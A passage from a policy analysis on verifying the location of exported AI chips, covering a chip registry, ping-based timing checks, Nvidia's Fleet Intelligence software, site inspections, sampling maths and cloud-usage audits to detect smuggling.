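| 20 March 2028: the 16 servers restart | 128 | 113–128 | Penang company | Penang | Licence B | 20 March 2028 |

Each chip's last verified date stays at 4 January for the first six weeks, although the servers change owners twice and cross two borders. If someone at the Singapore warehouse sends 16 of the servers, containing 128 chips, to China and forges the delivery note, only 896 chips respond from Johor on 15 February. The records for the missing 128 still show 4 January and become overdue in March. The shipment filings that BIS relies on today would not reveal the loss.

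The five failed chips are harder to check. A dead chip can't attest, so a dishonest operator could report working chips as dead and sell them. Failure statistics help a little. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the Johor data centre should expect four or five failures a year. If failures are independent, it would have 12 or more in only about one year in 350, so a claim of 12 would justify a visit. Newer chips may fail more often, though, and a patient thief could take two or three a year without standing out. It is safer to supply a replacement only after the operator returns the dead chip.

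With the replacements, the supplier has shipped 1,029 chips under a licence for 1,024. Without a record of the five returns, an official could mistake the replacements for an excess shipment, and a smuggler could claim that extra chips were replacements.

Two of the five new chips are in the servers that go to Penang, so a packing list based on the builder's original paperwork would be wrong about two of the 128 chips. The registry would list the right ones because each chip's record includes its current server. The registry could also reject the Penang company as the recorded owner until BIS had issued Licence B. It could not stop the data centre from shipping the servers anyway, but the chips would then either miss their next Monday check or respond from the wrong place.

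At the end of March 2028 the registry has 1,029 records, covering 896 chips in Johor, 128 in Penang and five in the repair depot. The records for the five chips in the depot stay open until the depot repairs the chips or a recycler shreds them in front of a witness.

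## Checking a chip's location by software

In the Johor example, the registry checked 1,024 chips remotely every Monday. It could do this with ping-based location verification, which times a chip's signed reply to a message to calculate the farthest away the chip can be. The idea draws heavily on *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), in which Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy compared ways of locating chips and found timing the most promising.

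### Timing a signed reply

A landmark server is a trusted computer at a known place. It carries out the same attestation check that proves a chip's identity, but with a clock running:

1. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts the clock.
2. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives, then checks the signature.
4. It converts the time into a maximum distance and sends the result to the registry.

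The distance follows from a short formula:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The formula divides by two because the message travels both ways. Suppose a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so the chip is at most 300 × 3 ÷ 2 = 450 km away. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which lowers the limit to 300 km.

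The nearest part of mainland China is about 2,200 km from Singapore. A signal from Singapore would take at least 22 milliseconds to travel there and back through fibre, and nearly 15 at the speed of light in a vacuum, so a chip that responds in 3 milliseconds is not in mainland China. But it could be in Singapore, across the strait in Johor, or on one of the nearby Indonesian islands.

The 450 km limit is the safer of the two because it is based on the speed of light, which no signal can exceed. IAPS warns that private fibre lines can carry messages faster than ordinary internet routes, so a limit based on typical internet speeds would be easier to defeat. The choice hardly matters in Singapore, since either limit rules out China.

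### Where the servers stand

The result depends heavily on how close the server is to the chip. The table shows invented but realistic reply times for one chip in Johor.

| Landmark server | Fastest reply | Limit in fibre | Limit at the speed of light | What the reply shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same building | 0.2 ms | 20 km | 30 km | The chip is in the local area |
| Singapore | 3 ms | 300 km | 450 km | It is not in mainland China |
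| Tokyo | 75 ms | 7,500 km | 11,250 km | It could be anywhere in China or South-East Asia |
| Frankfurt | 160 ms | 16,000 km | 24,000 km | Almost nothing |

One good server nearby is more useful than a dozen on other continents. Adding distant servers does not help here because the areas allowed by the Tokyo and Frankfurt replies each contain the whole area around Singapore.

Checks are harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to answer a Hanoi server in less than a millisecond to rule out its being in China, since no signal travels faster than light. A server inside the data centre could receive a reply in that time if the chip signs quickly enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a 2025 proposal for secure processors attached to AI chips, would let one such processor act as the landmark for another.

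According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide, and a network around the countries that worry BIS most could be smaller. Operators could rent the servers from cloud companies but would have to protect them well, because anyone who controls a landmark can falsify its measurements. Placing two landmarks, run by different organisations, near each large cluster of data centres would make falsification harder.

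### Why a slow reply proves little

Real replies take longer than the formula's minimum because internet cables don't run in straight lines, messages wait in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the limit in fibre, or 150 km at the speed of light. If signing took 5 milliseconds, the Johor chip's reply would reach Singapore after 8 milliseconds instead of 3, and the safer limit would grow from 450 to 1,200 km, which would still rule out China.

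If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the check could no longer rule out that the chip was in Guangzhou, but the chip might also be in Johor behind a congested connection. The registry should record such a chip as unverified, because a slow reply is not evidence that it has moved to China.

Congestion can only delay a reply, so the server can try many times and keep the fastest result. If only one try in ten is quick enough and the delays are independent, the chance that a chip at its declared location fails all 50 tries is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent.

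An owner could slow the replies, but this would only enlarge the area where the chip might be. AI Frontiers points out that an area covering most of the globe is itself a warning sign.

Changes in a chip's reply time can reveal more than a single reply. IAPS suggests recording the normal reply time and investigating any sudden shift, although a change in the network can also cause one. Comparing chips at the same site would help to distinguish a network change from a moved chip. If replies from all 1,024 chips in Johor slow from 3 to 9 milliseconds on the same day, the data centre has probably changed its internet connection, but if replies from only 128 of them slow, someone may have moved 16 servers to Penang.

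### Other ways to find a chip

According to IAPS, satellite positioning is typically accurate to within 3 to 100 metres, compared with 10 to 1,000 km for timing. But the chip would calculate and report its own position from radio signals, and IAPS says faking those signals can cost as little as $200. The signals also often can't get through a data centre's walls.

A chip could instead report which phone masts and Wi-Fi routers it can detect. This locates a device to within about 50 to 500 metres in most cities. But AI chips would need an antenna, and somebody would have to keep the map of transmitters current. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Mike Borza of the chip-design company Synopsys calls Google's old survey of Wi-Fi hotspots "quite obsolete".

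The cheapest way to check a chip's location is to look up the internet address from which it connects. This check is easy to fool, because ordinary commercial services let users appear to be in another country. The IETF's *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads*, an internet-standards proposal since replaced by a newer draft, gives this weakness as a reason to tie location to hardware. An address lookup is still worth doing, because it costs almost nothing and some smugglers are careless.

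Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida told Semiconductor Engineering about a different approach, in which systems in the same place regularly contact one another and detect if one leaves. This shows whether the systems are still together, but not where they are. Tehranipoor co-founded a company that has developed this technology, so he has an interest in promoting it.

Neighbour checks would catch someone who takes 16 servers out of a hall of 128, but not a smuggler who moves all 128 or diverts them before installation. They would work best alongside timing checks, because a landmark could establish roughly where the hall is and the neighbour checks could show that no server has left it.

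### What "continuous" means

Conklin wants continuous monitoring, but each location check covers only one moment, so a programme must choose how often to repeat it. The table assumes that there are a million chips and that one check in 1,000 fails for an innocent reason.

| Interval | Checks per day | False alarms per day | Longest gap between checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 24 million | 24,000 | 1 hour |
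| Daily | 1 million | 1,000 | 1 day |
| Weekly | 143,000 | 143 | 7 days |

Daily checks at large or risky sites and weekly checks elsewhere would probably be enough. Hourly checks would add little, because moving a server to another country and installing it there usually takes days, and BIS could not send an officer within the hour. The times should be unpredictable, unlike the Monday checks in the Johor example, so that nobody can plan around them.

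False alarms matter most if the chip shuts itself down after a failed check. *5G CATS* (2026), a study of location checks over 5G mobile networks, examines a design that erases a chip's secret key after one failure. Even if 99.9 percent of legitimate replies passed, a chip checked every hour would fail about nine checks a year, so almost every honest owner would soon lose chips. The study instead proposes short "execution leases", under which a chip that misses a check keeps its key but stops computing until it passes the next one.

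The same study shows that reply times on a mobile network depend mainly on when the network schedules each device to transmit, and only slightly on distance. In simulation, a 5G service designed for rapid, reliable messages reduced the variation in reply times to 2.6 milliseconds, which was low enough to reject every reply that had taken a 300 km detour. A real network may perform less well, and an attacker might imitate the phone company's equipment.

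### Data centres cut off from the internet

Some banks, defence companies and government laboratories keep their most sensitive computers off the internet, where no outside server can reach them. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, points out that the bill would let such sites use periodic on-site audits instead.

An isolated site could also have its own landmark, a sealed device that checks the chips over the internal network and stores the signed results for an inspector to collect. No information about the chips would leave the building between visits. But somebody could move the landmark and the chips together, so the inspector would have to confirm the landmark's location at each visit. The landmark could instead report its own position over a separate connection, if the operator allowed one.

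If owners could avoid the software checks by declaring a site offline, smugglers would do so too. An exporter should therefore have to tell BIS before shipment that a site will be offline, and agree to visits as a condition of the sale. An operator that connects its chips for six months and then says it has taken them offline should expect an early visit.

### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's fleet software

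Engineers have demonstrated timed checks on Nvidia's H100, although Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's cloud service, which suggests that a landmark network could start without new buildings or equipment. The demonstration tested the principle, but a working system would have to deal with thousands of sites and with owners who want it to fail.

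In December 2025 Nvidia announced optional software that helps data centres monitor their chips' temperature, power use and faults. The software can read information from the chips but can't change their settings. Its dashboard groups machines into "compute zones" based on where the customer enrolled them. Nvidia stressed that its chips contain no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

The announcement did not mention smuggling. But according to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that the software could also estimate a chip's location from how long messages took to reach Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia had demonstrated this privately. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that the product would monitor "fleet health, integrity, and inventory", but did not confirm that it could locate chips.

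Nvidia released the product free to all its data-centre customers in May 2026, as Fleet Intelligence. It checks daily, or on demand, that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. These attestation checks work only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. For the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, the product can monitor the chips' health but can't give the same proof of their identity. The H100 prototype suggests that this limit comes more from the product than from the chip.

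On 30 November 2026, the day before Jensen Huang was due to begin three days of hearings in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia now describes the product as a way for customers to verify their chips' identity and location for BIS audits. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that called the policy a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

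The requirement targets the right kind of customer, since Megaspeed was this kind of company. But Fleet Intelligence covers only just over 100,000 chips so far, fewer than the 136,000 or more that Megaspeed alone imported. The requirement also leaves out other foreign buyers, such as universities and manufacturers, unless Nvidia extends it. Nvidia's product descriptions don't state how accurately Fleet Intelligence locates a chip.

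The customer also installs the software on its own machines. If it removes the software or never switches the server on, the dashboard shows nothing. Noticing the gap requires a full list of the chips that should be reporting, which the registry is meant to provide. Nvidia has its own sales records, but it would be checking customers it hopes to sell to again, the same conflict of interest that weakened the Gujarat audits. BIS could reduce the problem by receiving the signed results directly instead of relying on reports that the customer or Nvidia prepares.

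### Identifying a chip by its physical fingerprint

Every timed check assumes that only the right chip can sign the reply. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying the chip by a fingerprint instead of a secret key, because someone with physical access could extract the key. The fingerprint consists of small physical differences between chips of the same model, which would be much harder to copy than a key.

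In small tests, their method was up to 100 percent accurate at recognising chips it had already measured. A registry would need it to work among hundreds of thousands of chips, and to keep working as they aged, warmed up or received new software. Even if the method failed to recognise only one chip in 1,000, a weekly check of a million chips would raise 1,000 false alarms each week.

The fingerprint also has to be part of the timed exchange. If the chip produced it separately, it would identify the chip but not show how far away it was. For now, fingerprints would be most useful as a second test when a chip's signature is valid but something else looks wrong. Manufacturers could prepare by recording each chip's fingerprint before it leaves the factory, because later fingerprints are only useful if there is an earlier one to compare them with.

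### Whether a mandate is feasible

Supporters of the Chip Security Act have argued from the start that the technology exists. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of it was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia would need only to update its firmware, the software built into the chip. Petrie, who had worked on firmware at Intel, did not expect this to be much work.

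The chip industry disagreed. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Transformer reports that the groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full review of technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

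Foster challenged this in a November 2026 interview with *MIT Technology Review*. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the measures. He said they never put this in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account.

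Foster's account would be weak evidence by itself, because he cosponsors the bill and is giving one side's memory of private conversations. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. Less than three weeks later, it told foreign neoclouds to use software that verifies where their chips are, and it would be unlikely to do that if it thought the software could not work.

The association fairly calls software location checks new, since no government has required them for AI chips. Its strongest objection is that they are untested. A prototype and a commercial dashboard show that the method works when owners cooperate, but not how often it would fail against a well-funded smuggler.

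Whether checking a chip's location is feasible depends on what the law requires. IAPS distinguishes between finding any chip anywhere and showing that a chip is not in a forbidden country. It considers the narrower task feasible soon with software alone, while the broader one still has unsolved problems. For a new chip in a connected data centre near a landmark, the narrower task looks easily achievable. Timing could not satisfy a rule that required the exact building or covered chips in crates. The association's objection is also weaker against the bill as drafted, which according to Newsroom America would accept facility inspections or company attestations as well as timed signals.

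Estimates of how long it would take vary widely. Transformer reports that IAPS has suggested as little as six months, while Avellar and Grunewald, also writing for IAPS, list timing-based checks among the methods that would take about a year. Scher and Thiergart consider it highly feasible but allow two to four years. Most of the optimistic figures come from a small group of researchers who favour the idea, and the main sceptics represent companies that would have to carry it out.

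A public trial would settle more questions than another exchange of letters. BIS could enrol 10,000 chips at volunteer data centres for six months, hire an independent team to try to defeat the checks, and publish how often the checks failed chips that were at their declared location and passed chips that were not. This would provide much of the feasibility review that the trade groups asked for in 2025.

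### What a location leaves out

In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Joseph Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist in Washington, accepts that smuggling is a real problem but doubts that location data would help much. He points out that a chip in a Singapore server could be running cloud services for an American company or training AI models for an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. He would rather monitor who buys chips, how they use them and whether they are likely to divert them.

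Hoefer is right that a chip's location does not show how it is used. Chips in Johor that a Chinese company rents remotely would pass every timed check, and BIS needs the customer and ownership checks in its November 2026 rule to find that company. But a registry supplies some of the context Hoefer finds missing, because it records who owns each chip and where it should be. If a restricted chip turns up in Shenzhen without a licence, the export is illegal whoever is using it. Timed checks might have shown much sooner that about 50,000 of Megaspeed's processors were missing, although they could not have shown who rented its processors.

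Hoefer also argues that tracking would create new security risks, and that users could easily disable location signals or route them through other networks. Rerouting defeats an internet address lookup, but it slows a timed reply, so it can't make a distant chip appear closer. If the owner disables the check, the chip's record becomes overdue.

Software that can only report a chip's rough location is a much smaller security risk than software that can switch the chip off. Tao Burga told Semiconductor Engineering that location verification "doesn't really add a new attack surface", unlike geofencing, which disables a chip outside an approved area. This slightly understates the risk, since any software that answers messages from outside can contain a flaw.

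Hoefer warns that a central file of locations could also help a spy or a saboteur. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a possible remedy, in which the device measures its own distance from the landmarks and proves only that it is "in an allowable area". BIS would then learn whether the chip had passed without learning where it was, though it would have less information for tracing the chip if it later disappeared.

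Hoefer's last objection is that honest companies would bear most of the burden. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a base in Malaysia, made a similar complaint about the November 2026 rule. He told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance". But he said his company would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to use it helped those customers get approval. Nvidia can require the software, but only BIS can make approval easier in return for using it. BIS's November rule exempts buyers with an American parent company but offers no exemption for proving where chips are.

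## Choosing inspections and other checks to back up the software

If 128 of the 1,024 chips in the invented Johor data centre stop responding to the registry, officials can't tell from the software whether the chips were stolen or lost power. Chips in crates don't respond either, and stocks can be large. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting to go to mainland China. Officials need other evidence to find out what is in a crate or an unresponsive server.

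Avellar and Grunewald rate ten checks, including timed replies, by how hard each would be to evade. The table leaves out two that concern an exporter's due diligence on its customers, both of which they rate medium.

| Check | Who can carry it out | Effectiveness | Intrusion on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Low | None |
| Site visit | Auditor or BIS | High | High |
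| Fixed cameras | Auditor or BIS | Medium | Some, mainly during set-up |
| Live video walkthrough | Auditor or BIS | Medium | Some |
| Random return request | Auditor or BIS | High | Some |
| Timed replies | Exporter or chip owner, using the chip maker's servers | High | None |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Auditor | Low | None |
| Audit of cloud customers | Cloud company, then auditor or BIS | Medium | Some |

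The ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgement, and they did not test any of the checks. They judged the checks against three opponents: a well-funded organisation with links to a state, a company that buys through shell firms, and a broker set up to supply forbidden buyers. A check rates "high" if all three would find it difficult to evade, "medium" if a sophisticated opponent could get around it, and "low" if a moderately funded opponent could defeat it alone. They considered only checks that could start within about a year at a reasonable cost, so the list is a guide to what BIS could do soon.

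### Tracing documents and visiting sites

Tracing sampled chips through their paperwork can serve as a routine check as well as an admission test. Certifiers of sustainable commodities use a similar method to confirm that every firm in a supply chain meets their standards. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS build an online platform where language models compare the documents, so that the agency can review far more of them. The software should flag an invoice that lists more chips than the licence allows, but it would probably pass a complete set of forged papers that agree with one another.

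For a site visit, the operator first sends the inspector the same papers: its licence, end-use statement, receiving logs, a list of serial numbers and a map of the racks. At the site, the inspector looks for a random sample of the chips, compares them with the operator's inventory database, and takes photographs marked with the time and place. The inspector then files a report on any discrepancies, which BIS can consult when the operator next applies for a licence.

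Inspectors have to draw their sample from the registry's list of chips that should be at the site. An inspector who picks servers from the racks can only pick ones that are there, and so will never find that one is missing.

Even without a list, a visit can expose a large fraud. An eight-chip H100 server can draw about 10 kilowatts under full load, so 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers need about 12.5 megawatts, plus cooling. If the building has a two-megawatt electricity supply, most of the chips are somewhere else or switched off.

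Inspectors who visit only the sites an owner declares can miss a secret one. Avellar and Grunewald point to Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, failed to detect a clandestine weapons programme partly because it concentrated on known facilities. This problem is smaller for chips if the registry records every chip at the factory, because a smuggler can then fill a secret data centre only with chips that are missing from somewhere else. The exceptions are older chips that nobody has registered and rejects that left the factory without a record.

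### Testing that the servers work

An inspector who only compared labels with a list would have missed the deception that prosecutors allege in the 2026 Super Micro case. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the three defendants, including an executive and another senior employee, allegedly used dummy servers to stand in for equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during the inspection.

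The more carefully a smuggler copies the serial numbers, the better the replicas will match the inspector's list. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs and to examine the labels for tampering. A visit could include this test:

1. The inspector chooses a server from the registry's list and watches staff open it and switch it on.
2. The inspector connects a government or auditor's computer directly to the server and asks each chip for a signed reply.
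3. The computer times the reply. A working chip in the same room should answer within a few milliseconds, while a request relayed to China would take at least 15.
4. The server runs a demanding calculation for a few minutes while the inspector watches its power use.

A heater inside the replica could imitate the power use, but it could not produce the signed reply. Running the full test on every server would be slow, so inspectors could ask for signed replies from the whole sample and run the calculation on only a few machines.

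Avellar and Grunewald also propose that inspectors compare the credentials of the people they meet with those the company sent in advance. That might not have exposed the supposed legal assistant, because someone who plans an impersonation can send false credentials too. The inspector should call the law firm on a number from a public directory.

### How many chips to check

An inspector doesn't need to check every chip to have a good chance of finding that some have gone. If the inspector chooses chips at random from a large site, the chance of finding at least one gap is:

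chance = 1 − (1 − share missing)^number checked

Suppose 5 percent of the chips are missing and an inspector checks 59 at random. Each check has a 95 percent chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance of finding all 59 in place is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent. The inspector therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing. If only 1 percent of the chips were missing, the inspector would miss the loss more often than not.

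| Share missing | Chance that 59 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

At three minutes per chip, checking 59 chips takes about three hours and checking 299 takes about 15 hours, a full day's work for two inspectors.

The number of checks needed to find a given percentage loss depends little on the size of the site. In Johor, with 10 of 1,024 chips missing, the inspector would need 264 checks instead of 299, because each chip found in place leaves fewer places where one could be missing. At a site with 100,000 chips, 299 checks would still be enough to find a 1 percent loss, but that is 1,000 chips. If a thief took only 100 chips, or 0.1 percent, the inspector would need nearly 3,000 checks to have the same chance of noticing. Large sites should therefore get larger samples, even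 though a sample of 59 would detect the same percentage loss at a site of any size.

The formula also assumes that each check is independent. It is quicker to open eight servers and check all eight chips in each than to open 64 servers, but smugglers usually take whole servers. If 5 percent of the servers are missing, looking for eight servers gives only a 34 percent chance of finding that any are missing, however many chips each contains. Looking for one chip in each of 59 servers raises that chance to 95 percent.

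Some chips will be missing for innocent reasons. If repairs have left half a percent of the registry's entries out of date, an inspector who checks 59 chips at an honest site has about a one-in-four chance of finding at least one missing. One missing chip is therefore a reason to ask for the repair receipt and check more chips, but it isn't enough to accuse anyone of smuggling.

### Why visits should be unpredictable

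The 95 percent figure applies only if the chips that are missing on an ordinary day are also missing on the day of the visit. An operator who knows the date can bring servers back or borrow them from another site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version of the bill a House committee passed in March 2026 calls only for "periodic on-site audits or inventories". "Periodic" allows a fixed timetable, though it does not require one. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but her point does not depend on it, and she is right that visits have to be random or come at very short notice.

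If inspectors visit a site every year on 1 March, an operator who sells servers on 2 March has almost a year before anyone looks for them. If the site instead had a one-in-twelve chance of a visit each month, inspectors would still come once a year on average, but there would be a 41 percent chance of a visit within six months of the sale, whatever the date of the sale.

A company with several sites could also show inspectors the same servers twice. If inspectors went to Johor in March and Penang in June, an owner with a data centre in each place but enough servers for only one could move them between visits. Inspectors should sometimes visit both sites on the same day, or fit tamper-evident seals to the servers they have counted. Daily timed checks would also help, since the servers would have to be offline during the move.

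Unannounced visits may be impossible in countries where foreign officials need the host government's permission. A local auditor with a contractual right of entry could arrive within hours. If even the auditor must give a day's notice, the operator should have to keep the servers running until the auditor arrives, so that the software can detect any that are removed.

### Watching by camera

Video is cheaper than a visit, and Avellar and Grunewald describe two ways to use it. One is remote inspection, in which fixed cameras cover the server rooms and a BIS official or auditor views the video through a secure connection. Each camera carries a secret key that proves which device recorded the video, much as a chip's key proves its identity. Each camera is in view of at least one other, which will record anyone who covers or moves it.

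Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras in this way. The IAEA seals them in cases that reveal tampering. UN inspectors in Iraq also used remote-controlled cameras to watch missile-engine test stands. One nuclear system adds laser scanners that detect movement across an invisible boundary around the guarded items, so a forger would have to fake the laser readings as well as the pictures. The IAEA's cameras are not for sale. Avellar and Grunewald found a commercial model with suitable digital certificates but could not confirm that it records a time and place in its video.

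Cameras work well for nuclear material partly because the material is supposed to stay still. In a busy data centre, technicians open racks and carry parts in and out every day, and a camera can't show whether a returned server still contains the same chips. Cameras would be more useful in a warehouse, where crates should stay closed for weeks and timed replies are impossible.

In a live walkthrough, a staff member carries the camera and the auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask to see the outside of the building, then a particular rack, then the serial numbers inside a server chosen at random. Staff may also have to hold up a code the auditor has just read out. Unexpected requests make it harder to pass off an old recording as live. The medium rating is partly because software can now generate false video in real time.

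The auditor can make the deception harder by combining the video with the registry's checks. If staff unplug a server on camera, its eight chips should stop responding to the registry at that moment and start again when the power returns. A smuggler with the real server in China would need an accomplice there to follow the call and unplug it at the same time, and would still have to explain the slow responses. The auditor can also use a walkthrough to investigate a group of chips that has stopped responding, and may learn within an hour that a power supply has failed.

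### Asking for chips back

BIS or an auditor can also make a random return request, choosing serial numbers from the registry and telling the owner to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there confirm each chip's identity and send it back. Grunewald and Avellar call this check highly effective, but Grunewald co-wrote the CNAS report (2023) that proposed it.

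Owners would lose little computing power, since data centres already replace chips that fail and BIS could lend substitutes from a reserve. The embassies would have more to do, and would need secure storage, a standard procedure and staff who can recognise a false serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would limit the cost by starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

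One argument for the short deadline is that it helps to confirm that a chip was already in the country. Meeting the deadline is weaker evidence than it appears, because a flight from Shenzhen to Singapore takes about four hours, and a smuggler with a cooperative buyer could get a small number of chips back in two days. Using an established carrier would help, particularly if the carrier had to collect the chip from the approved site within a few hours, because the smuggler would then need to have the chip there before the driver arrived.

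The embassy should also plug the chip in and request a signed reply from it, since a good replica or a real chip with another chip's label could pass a visual check. Newer machines mount several chips on a single liquid-cooled board, so removing one may be difficult and the owner may have to send the whole board.

Because each return request is inconvenient, officials would ask for only a few chips. If 5 percent of a site's chips were missing, asking for five every three months would give a 64 percent chance of choosing at least one missing chip within a year. Return requests would therefore be a useful deterrent but a poor substitute for a proper count.

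### CSET's comparison

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are more sceptical about both video and returned chips. Their CSET paper *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compares five kinds of location check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning, estimates based on the networks a chip connects to, and ping-based verification.

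They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based verification currently meet all four criteria. None of the other methods was secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

CSET's result conflicts with Avellar and Grunewald's high rating for return requests, which are a kind of mail-in inspection. The disagreement probably depends on how officials would carry out the requests. If owners can post a chip from anywhere and staff only read its label, the method isn't secure. Collecting chips from the site and requiring a signed reply would prevent the easiest frauds, although an owner could still bring a few chips back to the site in time. Return requests are therefore best used as an extra check on sites that officials also visit.

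CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, inspections and ping-based verification. For each scenario, it modelled both methods' costs and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification.

With so many scenarios, the result is unlikely to depend on one unlucky combination of inputs. It could still be wrong if a range is wrong in every scenario, for example by making all visits too expensive or all software too reliable. Other researchers' estimates suggest that the price of a visit matters a great deal. Avellar and Grunewald put the annual cost of a network of landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million. Aarne and Grunewald's estimate for random audits of a million chips matches the bottom of that range. The audits could therefore cost as little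 as the software, although they would take months to find what it might detect in a week. If a visit cost $15,000 instead of about $3,000, the audits would cost $12.6 million, slightly more than the top of the range for the servers.

CSET expects ping-based verification to scale better than inspections as companies install more chips, and this is the most convincing part of its argument. Doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the inspections needed, but the same landmark servers can check them all with modest additions.

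A comparison per dollar also depends on what counts as detecting a diverted chip. When a chip stops responding, the software produces only a lead, and someone may have to visit the site to learn whether the chip is in China, in a repair depot or unplugged. Part of the cost of that visit should be counted as a cost of the software. Inspections also find things that the software can't, such as chips that never left their crates. The first few visits to sites with such chips may be worth far more than the average visit in a simulation.

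CSET researchers concluded that ping-based location checks would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". They also warned that the checks have significant shortcomings, which limit their overall value and have received too little attention. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the added costs could deter some smuggling, but that exactly how much is "unknowable". He would keep physical inspections as a supplement, especially for following up leads.

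The researchers recommend that BIS initially let companies choose their own method, provided it meets the four criteria, and decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. A single organisation should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several sales, and an independent body certified by BIS should run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest. The trial would also let BIS replace the simulation's estimates of the cost of visits and the number of false leads with real figures.

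### Who is using the chips

A chip can pass every location check even if a prohibited user is using it. If a Chinese company were renting the Johor servers over the internet, an inspector would still find the right chips in the right racks.

One simple check is whether a customer's stated use for the chips fits its business, which an auditor can judge from company registers, annual reports and financial statements. The auditor should question a small biology laboratory that rents thousands of chips, for example. But a smuggler can set up or buy a company whose business would justify the order, so Avellar and Grunewald rate this check low.

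An audit of the cloud company itself provides better evidence. The company gathers its records of which chips it allocated to each customer, together with bills and usage data, and works out how much computing each customer received:

operations = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds in use × number of chips

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company report the totals twice a year to BIS or an approved auditor. They wrote in the summer of 2026, before export rules directly covered cloud access. These audits now have an immediate use because the November rule limits renting to Chinese companies.

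Auditors would need to adjust the calculation for that purpose, because the November rule limits computing power at any one time. Suppose one Chinese customer uses 758 H100s for 30 days and another uses 1,516 for 15 days, both at 40 percent of the chips' peak speed. Each performs about 7.8 × 10^23 operations, but the first stays just within the limit while the second has twice the permitted capacity. An auditor who looked only at six-monthly totals could not distinguish between them.

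The audit should also account for every chip the company owns. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 4.38 million chip-hours to sell in six months. If its customer invoices cover only 3.5 million, the remaining 880,000 might be idle time or an unrecorded customer. The electricity bill can help auditors tell which. An H100 can draw about 700 watts when busy, so 880,000 busy hours could use around 600 megawatt-hours, while idle chips would use far less.

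These records don't show who is behind an account, so the auditor would have to examine the ownership of the largest customers and ask those that resell computing power to name their own customers. The auditor could also pose as a customer with suspicious ownership and see whether the cloud company would serve it.

A user could try to avoid attention by renting a little computing power from each of several providers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share warning signs with one another, as American banks do to detect fraud. The audits are also poorly suited to dangerous projects that need little computing power. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that these may include some weapons research, and a threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers would exclude it.

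Some companies may accept such audits to win approval. G42, an Emirati AI company, is developing a system intended to show how customers use its computing power. The system's reports would be more credible if an outside auditor could compare them with the original logs and bills.

### A schedule for low-risk and high-risk sites

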